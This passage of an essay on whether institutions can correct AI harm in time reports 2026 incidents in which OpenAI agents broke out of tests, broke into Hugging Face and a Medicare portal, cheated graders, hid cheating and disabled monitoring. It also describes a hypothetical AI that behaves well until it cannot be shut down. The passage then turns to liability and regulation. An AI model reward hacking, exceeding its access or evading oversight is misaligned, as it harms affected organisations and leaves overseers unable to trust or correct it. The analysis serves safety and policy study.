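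OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for public release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

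The known incidents are only some of those that happened. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had made 27 of these incidents public. Most were probably much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and the number doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded. But Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

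### How long correction took, and what happened meanwhile

All times in the table run from the date in the first column. For Hugging Face, that is the day agents first broke into its systems, although they had already misused an account and a program on other outside services on 9 July.

| Incident | Developer notices | Disclosure | Developer's response | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
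| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 8 days | 5 days (by Hugging Face), 10 days (by OpenAI) | 8 days to stop the test, 14 to stop the research model | 128 days to California's lawsuit |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | 54 days | 84 days, to the government | Live monitoring by October | 145 days to Australia's decision on new rules |
| Anthropic's breaches, from April | By 30 July | 3 to 4 months | Pauses, described on 31 August | FTC inquiry, reportedly already under way |
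| Escape of 20 September | Minutes | Within 5 days | About 2 hours to stop the run | 57 days, as part of California's lawsuit |

Premise 1 holds for the law but not for developers. Four months after the attack on Hugging Face, California had only filed a complaint, although that was quick compared with most of the lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT. Developers restricted their models within hours or days of understanding what was happening. Most of the delay came earlier, when they had not noticed the problem or had noticed it but not understood it.

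Premise 2 is harder to judge. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, an average of two or three a minute, which is not machine speed. A person who was watching and knew what to look for could have intervened, and OpenAI had more than two days to do so. But hours mattered during the alarm of 19 July. Between the alarm and the first attempt to stop the test, agents read 956 stored credentials and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

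The incident also shows a weakness in the formula for expected harm, which gives every action the same fixed chance of doing damage. These agents shared tools and stolen credentials, so one agent's discoveries made the others more dangerous. Harm can therefore grow faster than the number of copies. About 500 of the agents that used the message channel stayed out of the attack, but the 700 that took part were more than enough to carry it out.

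The harm was small. Albanese called the Medicare access minor, and neither intrusion is known to have destroyed anything important. Nobody can take back the copied data, but most of it was of little use to anyone outside the affected organisations. The harm was limited partly because the agents acted mainly to complete their tasks. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

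### What changed in the models

OpenAI's investigation suggests that training had encouraged agents to want to pass tests rather than do the work, which was the example of a bad value at the start of this account. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the attack. Agents also began to share more serious kinds of information with one another without permission.

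The research model was in training during the weeks when the message channel and the unauthorised internet access were open. Besides any harm it does before someone intervenes, a system in training may be rewarded for the behaviour and learn to repeat it, a risk that the speed objection leaves out.

Badly designed tasks made matters worse. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to join the channel when they had longer to work on a problem. Removing impossible tasks would probably prevent much of this conduct, but developers still wouldn't know what a model will do when a customer gives it an impossible task.

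OpenAI says it is now training its models on more examples of unauthorised access and its dangers, and adding automatic graders that penalise such behaviour during reinforcement learning. It has also set severity thresholds at which it will intervene in a training run. 1a3orn's objection to Bensinger implies this remedy, since designers choose what training penalises. It works only on conduct the graders can detect. The agents in July had already tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer, although OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive people. In October the company reported that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

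OpenAI's largest measured improvement came from instructions rather than retraining. In preliminary experiments, it ran the same test with the instructions and software it uses for its coding product, and the model's tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the original rate. This is good news for customers, but the weights were the same, so the model's values may not have changed. The old behaviour may return if OpenAI takes the instructions away, as it did in July.

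As far as OpenAI has described, the research model never got better values. OpenAI locked away its weights, which effectively corrects one model but leaves open whether the next one will be different. GPT-6.1 Astra's trouble staying within its limits suggests that at least one later model had a similar fault, though much of its training may have happened before OpenAI's changes took effect.

### What moved the developers

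No court or regulator ordered any of the pauses. OpenAI began to stop ExploitGym on 19 July because of its own alarm, before it knew of any link with Hugging Face. Its response to the escape in September also began with its own monitoring, and internal tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. By then the company faced a Senate inquiry and demands from several states, so fear of legal trouble may well have contributed. But the developers' own alarm explains the timing better.

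Outside pressure seems to have mattered more for disclosure. Hugging Face already knew that somebody had attacked it, had told the police and was looking for the culprit. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within a day of OpenAI's own alarm. Services Australia didn't know about its incident, and OpenAI waited 30 days to tell it. The incidents also differed in other ways, including how serious they looked, so two cases can't show that outside pressure explains the difference in timing. Still, a company has a stronger reason to own up quickly when the victim is likely to find out anyway.

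Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to notify the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. But outsiders still depend heavily on what developers choose to reveal. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has dealt constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. METR's investigators had better access, but they worked at OpenAI for only six days in total and needed the company's cooperation, whereas the US transport safety board didn't need Waymo's permission to investigate its cars.

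California is asking the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up profits from risky practices and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total might be far larger if the court instead counted, for example, each customer OpenAI misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

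California is suing OpenAI, but the state depends on the AI industry. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Wilf-Townsend feared that such dependence would make judges reluctant to rule against AI companies. The dependence did not stop California from suing, but no judge has yet had to decide how to deal with it.

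### Quick enough, or too late?

An optimist can read the year as a success for correction. Developers restricted the models within days of understanding the problem, and nobody is known to have suffered grave harm. Detection time fell from 54 days after the Medicare access to minutes in September, and the September escape was much less serious than the July attack. Better monitoring finds incidents that would earlier have gone unnoticed, so a growing list doesn't prove that the models are getting worse. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before it reached the public, which counts against premise 4.

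A pessimist will reply that nearly all the other corrections came after an intrusion, and that the companies could have chosen not to make them. OpenAI restarted its tests in July after repairing one fault and lost control again almost immediately. In September its agents escaped again, after a two-week pause and a long list of improvements. OpenAI maintains that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but staff had received an alarm on 27 June and let the test continue.

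The evidence clearly supports the optimist on detection and containment. The pessimist has the better case on values, because none of the developers has shown that retraining removed the tendency behind the attacks. The two also draw different lessons from the lack of serious damage. In July the agents had administrator-level control over part of Hugging Face's systems and used it to look for help with a test. Agents trying to delete data could have done so long before the eighth day, when OpenAI first noticed anything.

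## Harm that cannot be undone

Premise 3 of the speed objection is that some of the harm AI systems can do is irreversible. Whether harm can be undone often depends on more than the act that caused it. If the agents at Hugging Face had used their control of its systems to delete data, the damage would have depended largely on whether the company kept copies the agents could not reach.

The law professor Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Someone who spends the afternoon playing tennis never gets those hours back. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he uses a narrower test based on whether anyone can restore the earlier state, and whether what they can do is enough.

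### Four degrees of harm

Harms differ in how much anyone can do about them afterwards:

- An institution can cancel some harms, as the exchanges did when they voided trades after the flash crash.
- Somebody can repair others at a cost. Delta Air Lines, for example, had to reset its servers by hand after the CrowdStrike outage.
- Money can compensate for some harms without repairing them. A court can order a company to pay the family of a person its product killed.
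- A harm is beyond compensation if the victims are gone, or the courts are. The extreme case is an AI system that kills everyone, or gains so much power that no court can enforce a judgment against it.

Anyone who accepts that AI systems can cause deaths has to accept premise 3. The critic who says that money can compensate for nearly all harm is therefore arguing that societies already live with irreversible losses and put a price on them, rather than disputing the premise. Sunstein gives the example of US environmental law, which requires officials assessing damage to natural resources to count even the value people place on wild areas they will never visit. He adds that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from a loss of money without being infinitely bad. But a price is useful only while there is somebody to pay it and somebody to collect it, so the critic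 has no answer to harm that eliminates either.

The boundaries between these degrees are not sharp. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that a replanted forest may look just like the one farmers cleared but have a different ecology.

Institutions can also change how reversible a harm is. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency, worth tens of millions of dollars. No bank had the authority to cancel the transfer. But the program prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to agree on a response. In July most of them switched to a new version of the ledger that returned the money to the investors. A minority kept the old version, now called Ethereum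 Classic, on which the theft was never reversed.

Even a short correction delay can make harm permanent. A hospital may get stolen records taken offline within an hour of the theft, but it can't get the copies back if a hundred strangers have already downloaded them. An AI system can also destroy the means of repair, for example by deleting the backups along with the records.

### The value of waiting

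If an action may be impossible to undo, that is a reason to find out more before taking it. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this precise for the development of natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) did so for a motorway around Paris that would cut through public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Both found that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their average will make irreversible decisions too readily.

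Suppose a health service is thinking of replacing the records systems of its 100 hospitals with one run by AI. A hospital that switches can't go back, because it dismantles its old system and lets go of the staff who ran it. There is an 80% chance that the new system is sound and saves €10 million a year in total, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault and loses the service €25 million a year. The planners look two years ahead and expect outside tests to show by the start of the second year whether the system has the fault.

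| Choice | Two-year result if sound (€ million) | Two-year result if faulty (€ million) | Average (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch now | +20 | −50 | +6 |
| Wait a year, then switch without using the test results | +10 | −25 | +3 |
| Wait a year, then switch only if the tests find no fault | +10 | 0 | +8 |
| Switch now, if hospitals could switch back | +20 | −25 | +11 |

Switching now gains €6 million on average, but waiting for the tests gains €8 million, because the hospitals give up a year of savings but avoid being stuck with a faulty system. If they could switch back, they should switch now.

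Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let *S* be the second year's result from switching, with zero for not switching. The value of being able to learn before choosing is

E[max(*S*, 0)] − max(E[*S*], 0)

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. In the example this is 8 − 3, or €5 million. Waiting costs €3 million in average savings during the first year, which leaves the gain of €2 million in the table. The value of learning is never negative, because a planner who chooses after seeing the result can't do worse on average than one who chooses before. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses only averages.

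In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argues that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for an option to buy shares.

But waiting gains nothing if nobody learns anything in the meantime, as the table's second row shows. It can also do irreversible harm, because patients may die while a hospital waits for a diagnostic tool that would have saved them. OECD describes the same difficulty with climate policy, where early action may waste money that can't be recovered, while delay adds to irreversible warming. The value of waiting may also be small. In a study of Costa Rican forests that OECD cites, it mattered less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries.

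Economists also disagree about how far the result extends beyond all-or-nothing choices. Several papers found that it often fails when a planner can choose any amount of investment. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the real exceptions are few and probably unimportant in practice.

### When only use reveals the danger

The health service had reason to wait because somebody else was testing the system. If a fault shows up only when hospitals use the system, the planners learn nothing by waiting, so they should compare €6 million for switching now with €3 million for switching later. The case for delay can disappear if only an irreversible commitment produces the information, a point Charlier makes about genetically modified crops in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*.

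Two economic models of AI reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the dangers over time, however little it uses the technology. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up only when people are fairly sure the technology won't cause a disaster. Adoption should usually be slower if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. They expect private firms to move too fast, since firms bear only part of that damage.

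Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm is discovered only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. If adoption is reversible, even a pessimist may want to adopt quickly to learn about the harms. With the figures in the table, hospitals that could switch back should adopt the system immediately even if the chance of a fault were 44%, although above 29% it would lose money in an average year.

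This argument is weaker when adoption is irreversible, but it still applies. In Gans's model, the chance that a fault is discovered in the first year equals the share of hospitals that have switched. The health service therefore does best by switching 80 of its 100 hospitals at once, which gains €6.2 million on average. A trial in ten hospitals gains only €3.75 million, because it would miss the fault nine times out of ten. But if that trial were certain to reveal any fault, it would gain €7.8 million, almost as much as waiting for outside tests. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. The hospital figures support that advice only if a small experiment is likely to expose the danger.

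Both models also assume that "no news is good news", so that each period without a disaster makes a disaster less likely. Let *s* be the chance that a faulty system reveals its fault within a year. If it has a 20% chance of being faulty at the start and a year goes by without trouble, the chance falls to

0.2 × (1 − *s*) / (0.2 × (1 − *s*) + 0.8)

This is about 5% if *s* is 80%, but it stays at 20% if *s* is zero, however many years pass without incident. A system that behaves well until people can no longer remove it has an *s* of zero. If regulators follow Acemoglu and Lensman's advice and speed up adoption as their confidence grows, such a system will gain more power because of its good record.

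### Learning from small failures

Many researchers think that trouble will show up well before it becomes irreversible. Yudkowsky writes in his list for MIRI that developers must succeed on the "first critical try". In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) connects this phrase with the first time AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He replies that people will still learn from lesser failures, and might, for example, catch a system attempting to take over. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts that the critical try has to succeed, but expects developers to learn a lot from experiments and earlier mistakes.

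Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which succeeded the first time because engineers had practised under safer conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. Small failures can help developers prevent a large one only if they have the same causes as the large one, people notice them and identify their causes correctly, and developers make the necessary changes in time.

Many small failures give people many chances to notice one, understand it and act. But if the large failure has a cause of its own, none of the small ones will reveal it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the causes match, and that each of the other three conditions has an 80% chance of holding for any one small failure. A single small failure then has a 41% chance of preventing the large one. Five raise that chance to 78%, but no number of them can raise it above 80%.

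Fixes that work with an AI agent's familiar customers can fail when other people try to fool it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let Claude run a small vending machine in its offices. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to staff who asked, and ended the month with a loss. Anthropic noticed these mistakes and tried again with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, and the shop did much better. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where journalists were trying to fool it, it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

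### How aviation learned

Commercial aviation is strong evidence that an industry can learn from its failures. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977. From 2018 to 2022, the figure was one in 13.7 million. At four billion boardings a year, the older rate would mean over 11,000 deaths and the newer one about 290.

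The airline industry had to develop its ability to learn from mistakes. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what air traffic control's permission to approach allowed, and had descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United noticed the near miss, identified the cause and warned its own pilots. Three of the four conditions held, but the warning didn't reach TWA before the crash.

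Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from controllers and from crews at every airline, and has received more than two million. The aviation regulator, the FAA, generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This makes pilots much more likely to report near misses they might otherwise keep quiet about.

Even this system can be too slow. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX caused the plane's software to push its nose down repeatedly. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew regain control, but the crew's report left out important details, including which switches they had used to stop the software. The next day the same plane crashed with another crew, killing 189 people. Investigators soon suspected the software. The FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about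 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A second 737 MAX crashed 132 days after the first, killing 157 people. US regulators grounded the model three days later.

The two 737 MAX crashes had the same cause. Investigators correctly identified it within weeks of the first crash, but the response failed to prevent the second. Aviation could recover from that failure because a crash kills at most a few hundred people and leaves the investigators, the regulator and the rest of the fleet intact. Even so, the improvement in aviation safety since the 1960s took half a century and thousands of deaths. An industry whose worst accident would be beyond compensation can't rely on learning from that accident in this way, though it could still learn from smaller ones.

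Aircraft may also be easier to learn from than AI systems. A crack in a wing grows the same way whether or not an inspection is due, but an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested.

### A system that waits

An AI system that processes payments for a bank could have a goal its owners would never allow. If it knew they would shut it down if they found out, it would do its job honestly. After two good years, 50 banks might use it, and later a central bank might too. The system would act on its goal only once nobody could switch it off.

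The system still makes small mistakes, such as paying an invoice twice. Engineers correct them, which makes more banks willing to rely on the system but doesn't change its aim, because the mistakes have a different cause. Its payment records look like those of an honest system, so they give no one a reason to be suspicious. If one copy acts too early and tries to move money to an account it controls, staff may well notice but attribute the transfer to a software bug or an outside thief. If no copy acts early, the first visible sign comes when the harm is already irreversible.

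All four conditions can therefore fail together. Whether they do depends on how patient and accurate such a system is. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which collects replies to Yudkowsky, quotes the researcher Sam Marks as saying that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it. This would give developers some chances to catch them and try again. A system also has to judge when it is strong enough, and its weaker predecessors may misjudge this.

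Having many copies makes a warning more likely only to the extent that the copies decide independently. If each of 1,000 copies has a one in 1,000 chance per year of acting too early, and they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one exposes the others within a year. But if their shared weights make them always decide together, the chance of a warning is only one in 1,000.

The behaviour of AI agents in 2026 supports Marks's view, because they broke into other organisations' systems long before they could do anything catastrophic. But these agents are a biased sample, since a list of incidents would not include a system that was waiting for a better opportunity.

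A system that has been caught must also be corrected. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes safeguards that would let developers change course after they have built or released a model with bad values. A developer who discovers such a model can penalise its behaviour in training, but this may only teach the next model to wait longer before acting on the same aims. If the developer has already used the model to help train its successor, it may have passed its aims on.

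Without waiting for a real failure, developers could build a test in which the system seems to have irreversible power, and observe what it does. This would raise *s* above zero only if the system treats the test as real, and in 2025 OpenAI's o3 already inferred that researchers might be testing it.

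## Rules and liability that work before the act

The threat of liability can change conduct before anyone gets hurt, as when a carmaker strengthens its brakes because it expects lawsuits. This counts against premise 4 of the speed objection, which is that institutional correction works only after the harmful act. If the threat affects AI developers in the same way, they build in caution before release, so a court that takes three years to rule can still influence a system that acts in milliseconds. The same applies to deployers, the companies that use a developer's model.

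### When a precaution pays

A company that cares only about money will take a precaution if it costs less than the expected liability it removes. Let *C* be the cost of the precaution, *h* the amount by which it lowers the chance of an accident, *L* the damages, and *s* the chance that the company ever has to pay them. Payment comes after *t* years, and *i* is the discount rate, the annual return the company could earn on its money in the meantime. The company takes the precaution if

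*C* < *h* × *s* × *L* / (1 + *i*)^*t*

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that makes payments for businesses. Another month of testing would cost $10 million and lower the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The tests would prevent $20 million of harm on average, so they are worth doing. Whether the developer runs the tests depends on how much of that harm it expects to pay for.

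| What the developer expects | Fall in expected liability | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
| To pay in full, at once | $20 million | Yes |
| To pay after five years, at a discount rate of 10% | $12.4 million | Yes |
| The same delay, and only a 50% chance of having to pay | $6.2 million | No |
| The same delay and chance, with only $400 million to pay with | $2.5 million | No |

Delay does little harm here. At a discount rate of 10%, the developer would skip the tests only if a guaranteed penalty were more than seven years away. The median wait for a US federal civil trial, 33.7 months, reduces the $20 million to about $15.3 million. But for a start-up whose investors want 30% a year, the same wait reduces it to $9.6 million, slightly less than the tests cost. Long delays also give witnesses time to forget and companies time to go bankrupt, which lowers *s*.

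Courts can make up for a low *s* by awarding damages greater than the harm. If injurers pay only half the time, doubling the damages restores the incentive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) surveys this standard result. Larger awards don't help when the damages already exceed everything the company owns.

Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim. But deterrence works only as well as the developer's pre-release estimate of *h*. Fear of losses didn't prevent a fault at Knight Capital that nobody there had imagined. The threat of liability gives a company a reason to look harder for dangers, but the company may still miss those that nobody knows how to detect.

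### Does punishment have to be fast?

The calculation treats a distant penalty as only slightly smaller than an immediate one, but people often react to distant penalties much less than this implies. The best-known test of whether faster penalties help is HOPE, a probation programme that Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, started in 2004. Under ordinary probation, officers often overlooked failed drug tests for months and then asked a judge to send the offender to prison for years. HOPE tested people at random, at first about once a week, and jailed them for a few days soon after every violation.

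In an evaluation published in 2009, Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman randomly assigned 493 probationers to HOPE or ordinary probation and followed them for a year. In the HOPE group, 21% were arrested for a new crime, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. HOPE participants failed 13% of their drug tests, compared with 46% for the other group, and missed 9% of their appointments, compared with 23%. Judges revoked the probation of 7% of the HOPE group and 15% of the other group.

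These are very large effects, and they weren't replicated elsewhere. In 2016, Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported on a larger trial with about 1,500 probationers in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. After nearly two years on average, police had rearrested about 40% of the HOPE group and 44% of the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither trial isolated speed, because HOPE also made punishment more certain and less severe. The results therefore can't rule out that speed has an effect, but they are a good reason not to assume that fast punishment reliably works.

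Little of this carries over to firms. Someone craving a drug may hardly think about next year, but companies employ lawyers and accountants to think about lawsuits years away. HOPE's frequent testing may be more relevant to firms than the speed of its punishments, because testing raised the chance of being caught, which mattered more than the delay in the payment example. A regulator could copy this with frequent, unannounced checks on whether developers respond to their own alarms. Nobody has run such a trial on AI companies.

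Small, predictable penalties can also backfire. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) cites a study of daycare centres in which a fine for late collection made more parents come late. The parents apparently saw the fine as the price of extra childcare. A developer with billions in revenue might see California's $2,500 penalty per violation the same way.

### Liability compared with advance rules

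A government can impose rules in advance, such as a duty to test a system before release, instead of threatening to punish harm afterward. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, is economists' standard comparison of the two approaches. The choice depends on whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue them, and what each approach costs to run.

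Liability works best when the company knows more than officials do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. AI developers do know more. OpenAI's staff, for example, saw its agents' unauthorised messages in May 2026, months before any state attorney general heard of them. This argument for liability is weaker for a fault that the developer can't see either, such as an AI system's hidden aim. An advance rule that requires research into the danger may then do more good.

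Whether a company can pay for the harm it causes depends on its assets and the size of the harm. Anthropic could afford a $1.5 billion settlement, so liability for ordinary accidents should influence it. A small firm that builds an agent on someone else's model may own almost nothing, and some harms are too great for any company to compensate. If a company can lose at most $400 million, liability gives it no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion accident than a $1 billion one. Rules set in advance avoid this problem because a company must obey them whatever it owns.

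Companies are also less careful if they expect to escape a lawsuit. Chat records make it fairly easy for a family to connect a death with ChatGPT. Services Australia, by contrast, could do nothing about an intrusion it hadn't noticed. Suits are unlikely, too, when a system does a little harm to each of a million people, or when the law protects the system's user from being sued. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, note that immunity rules shield many officials and government agencies from claims, so liability gives them little reason to avoid AI agents that break the law.

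Liability usually costs less to administer than advance rules, because courts deal only with cases in which something went wrong, while a regulator has to check every company, including the careful ones. The difference is small for the most capable models, because only a handful of companies make them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that advance rules suit developers better than ordinary users, partly for this reason and partly because developers can more easily absorb the expense.

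Shavell concluded that societies already sensibly leave typical accidents mainly to liability and regulate major hazards to health and the environment directly. By the same reasoning, liability should cover most harm from AI systems, and advance rules should apply to the few developers whose models could do irreversible harm. A country can use both at once, as it does with drivers, who need a licence before they drive and pay damages if they injure someone.

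### Errors that nobody could predict

In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), the law professor Yesha Yadav argues that liability has already stopped working in algorithmic trading, where programs act at machine speed. Trading firms have to write their programs' instructions in advance, based on a guess about how the market will behave. Some of those guesses will be wrong however careful the firm is, and because markets are connected, a small mistake can become a very large loss. Yadav tests the three usual legal standards against this problem.

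A law that requires proof of intent catches only obvious manipulation, such as Sarao's spoofing. A program may flood an exchange with orders and cancel nearly all of them because this is the cheapest way to find a good price. That can disrupt the market for everyone else, even though the firm didn't mean to deceive anyone.

A negligence standard makes firms pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. In these markets, even reasonable conduct can cause enormous losses, and the firms are not held liable for them. If courts demand much more care, firms may take bigger risks to recover the cost of their precautions, and regulators will have more offenders than they can pursue.

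Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. Yadav contrasts trading firms with a toymaker that expects 5% of its toys to be faulty and sets money aside. A trading firm can't estimate its mistakes this way, and a single one may cost more than the firm owns. She suggests that if even minor errors could bankrupt a firm, it has little reason not to choose the riskier and more profitable strategy.

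Her argument is supported by the example of a firm with $100 million that can run one of two programs. Each year, the simple one earns $5 million and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, while the complex one earns $10 million and has a 3% chance of causing the same loss. If the firm had to pay in full, it would lose an average of $5 million a year with the simple program and $20 million with the complex one, so it should run neither. But because it can't lose more than $100 million, it gains an average of $4 million with the simple program and $7 million with the complex one, so strict liability leads it to choose the more dangerous program.

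But the result depends mainly on the firm's limited assets and much less on unpredictability. An insurer can cover errors it can't predict individually, as long as it can estimate how often they happen and how much they cost. If the law required this firm to buy insurance for the full $1 billion, at a price that reflected the risk, the firm would run neither program. Yadav herself proposes making exchanges contribute when a trader can't pay for an accident, which would give the exchanges a reason to supervise traders more closely.

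She also describes how hard it can be to divide blame. A faulty program at Goldman Sachs once bought about 800,000 option contracts in 17 minutes. By some estimates, that was hundreds of times the normal volume, yet other firms' programs kept trading with the faulty one at a profit until the exchanges unwound the deals. It is hard to say whether those firms should have paid for making things worse, because if their programs had all withdrawn, there might have been nobody left to trade with, as in the flash crash.

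*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs to sponsor the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. US negligence law generally limits liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen, and neither the user nor the developer could have foreseen that particular deal. One answer is that the company need only have been able to foresee this general kind of failure. Yao accepts that this establishes some duty of care, but not how to divide liability between user and developer. To decide that, he would have courts use the agent's logs to find the point at which it went beyond its task.

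Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks scholars exaggerate how unusual AI is. Patients also struggle to prove that treatment made them worse, since they might have got worse anyway, and courts have found ways to deal with this problem. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, like a bad batch of steel. This would matter in US law because companies are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, whereas a claim about a product's design usually requires evidence that a safer design was feasible.

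### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles some of these questions. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it counts software, including AI, as a product even when customers only reach it over the internet. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software based service" would therefore not help the company much in a European court.

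Several other changes raise the odds that a developer will have to pay. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if it refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's account is likely to be true. A manufacturer stays responsible for defects that arise from its updates or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. The directive mostly increases *s* in the formula and does not make courts faster.

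It also has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and lost or corrupted data that they didn't use for work. Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. An agent that escapes during training may not count as a product on the market. Companies can also defend themselves by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer whose model turned out to have a hidden aim would probably try it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

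### Making small accidents pay for large risks

Neither strict liability nor easier proof deals with a catastrophe after which nobody could collect damages. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that such catastrophes account for most of the expected harm from advanced AI. He wants courts to make developers pay for that risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when a system causes a smaller accident that shows a catastrophe was possible.

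Suppose that releasing a model carries a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $100 million. It also carries a 2% chance of a related accident that does $5 million of damage. If the developer knows that a court would add $5 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, its expected liability at release rises by 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, which equals the expected cost of catastrophe it would otherwise have ignored. The threat of damages influences the developer before the release and doesn't require any court to survive the catastrophe.

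The award in this example is 1,000 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the damage or more would be constitutional. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that current law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and restricts punitive damages. He admits that his remedies are controversial, though he thinks most critics doubt either that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that the remedies are politically feasible.

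Judges and juries would have great difficulty estimating the chance of catastrophe. If it were one in 100,000, the right punitive award would be $500 million, and if it were one in 1,000, $50 billion. Experts' estimates differ by much more than that factor of 100. But a court that awards no punitive damages in effect treats the risk as zero, which is hard to defend as an estimate.

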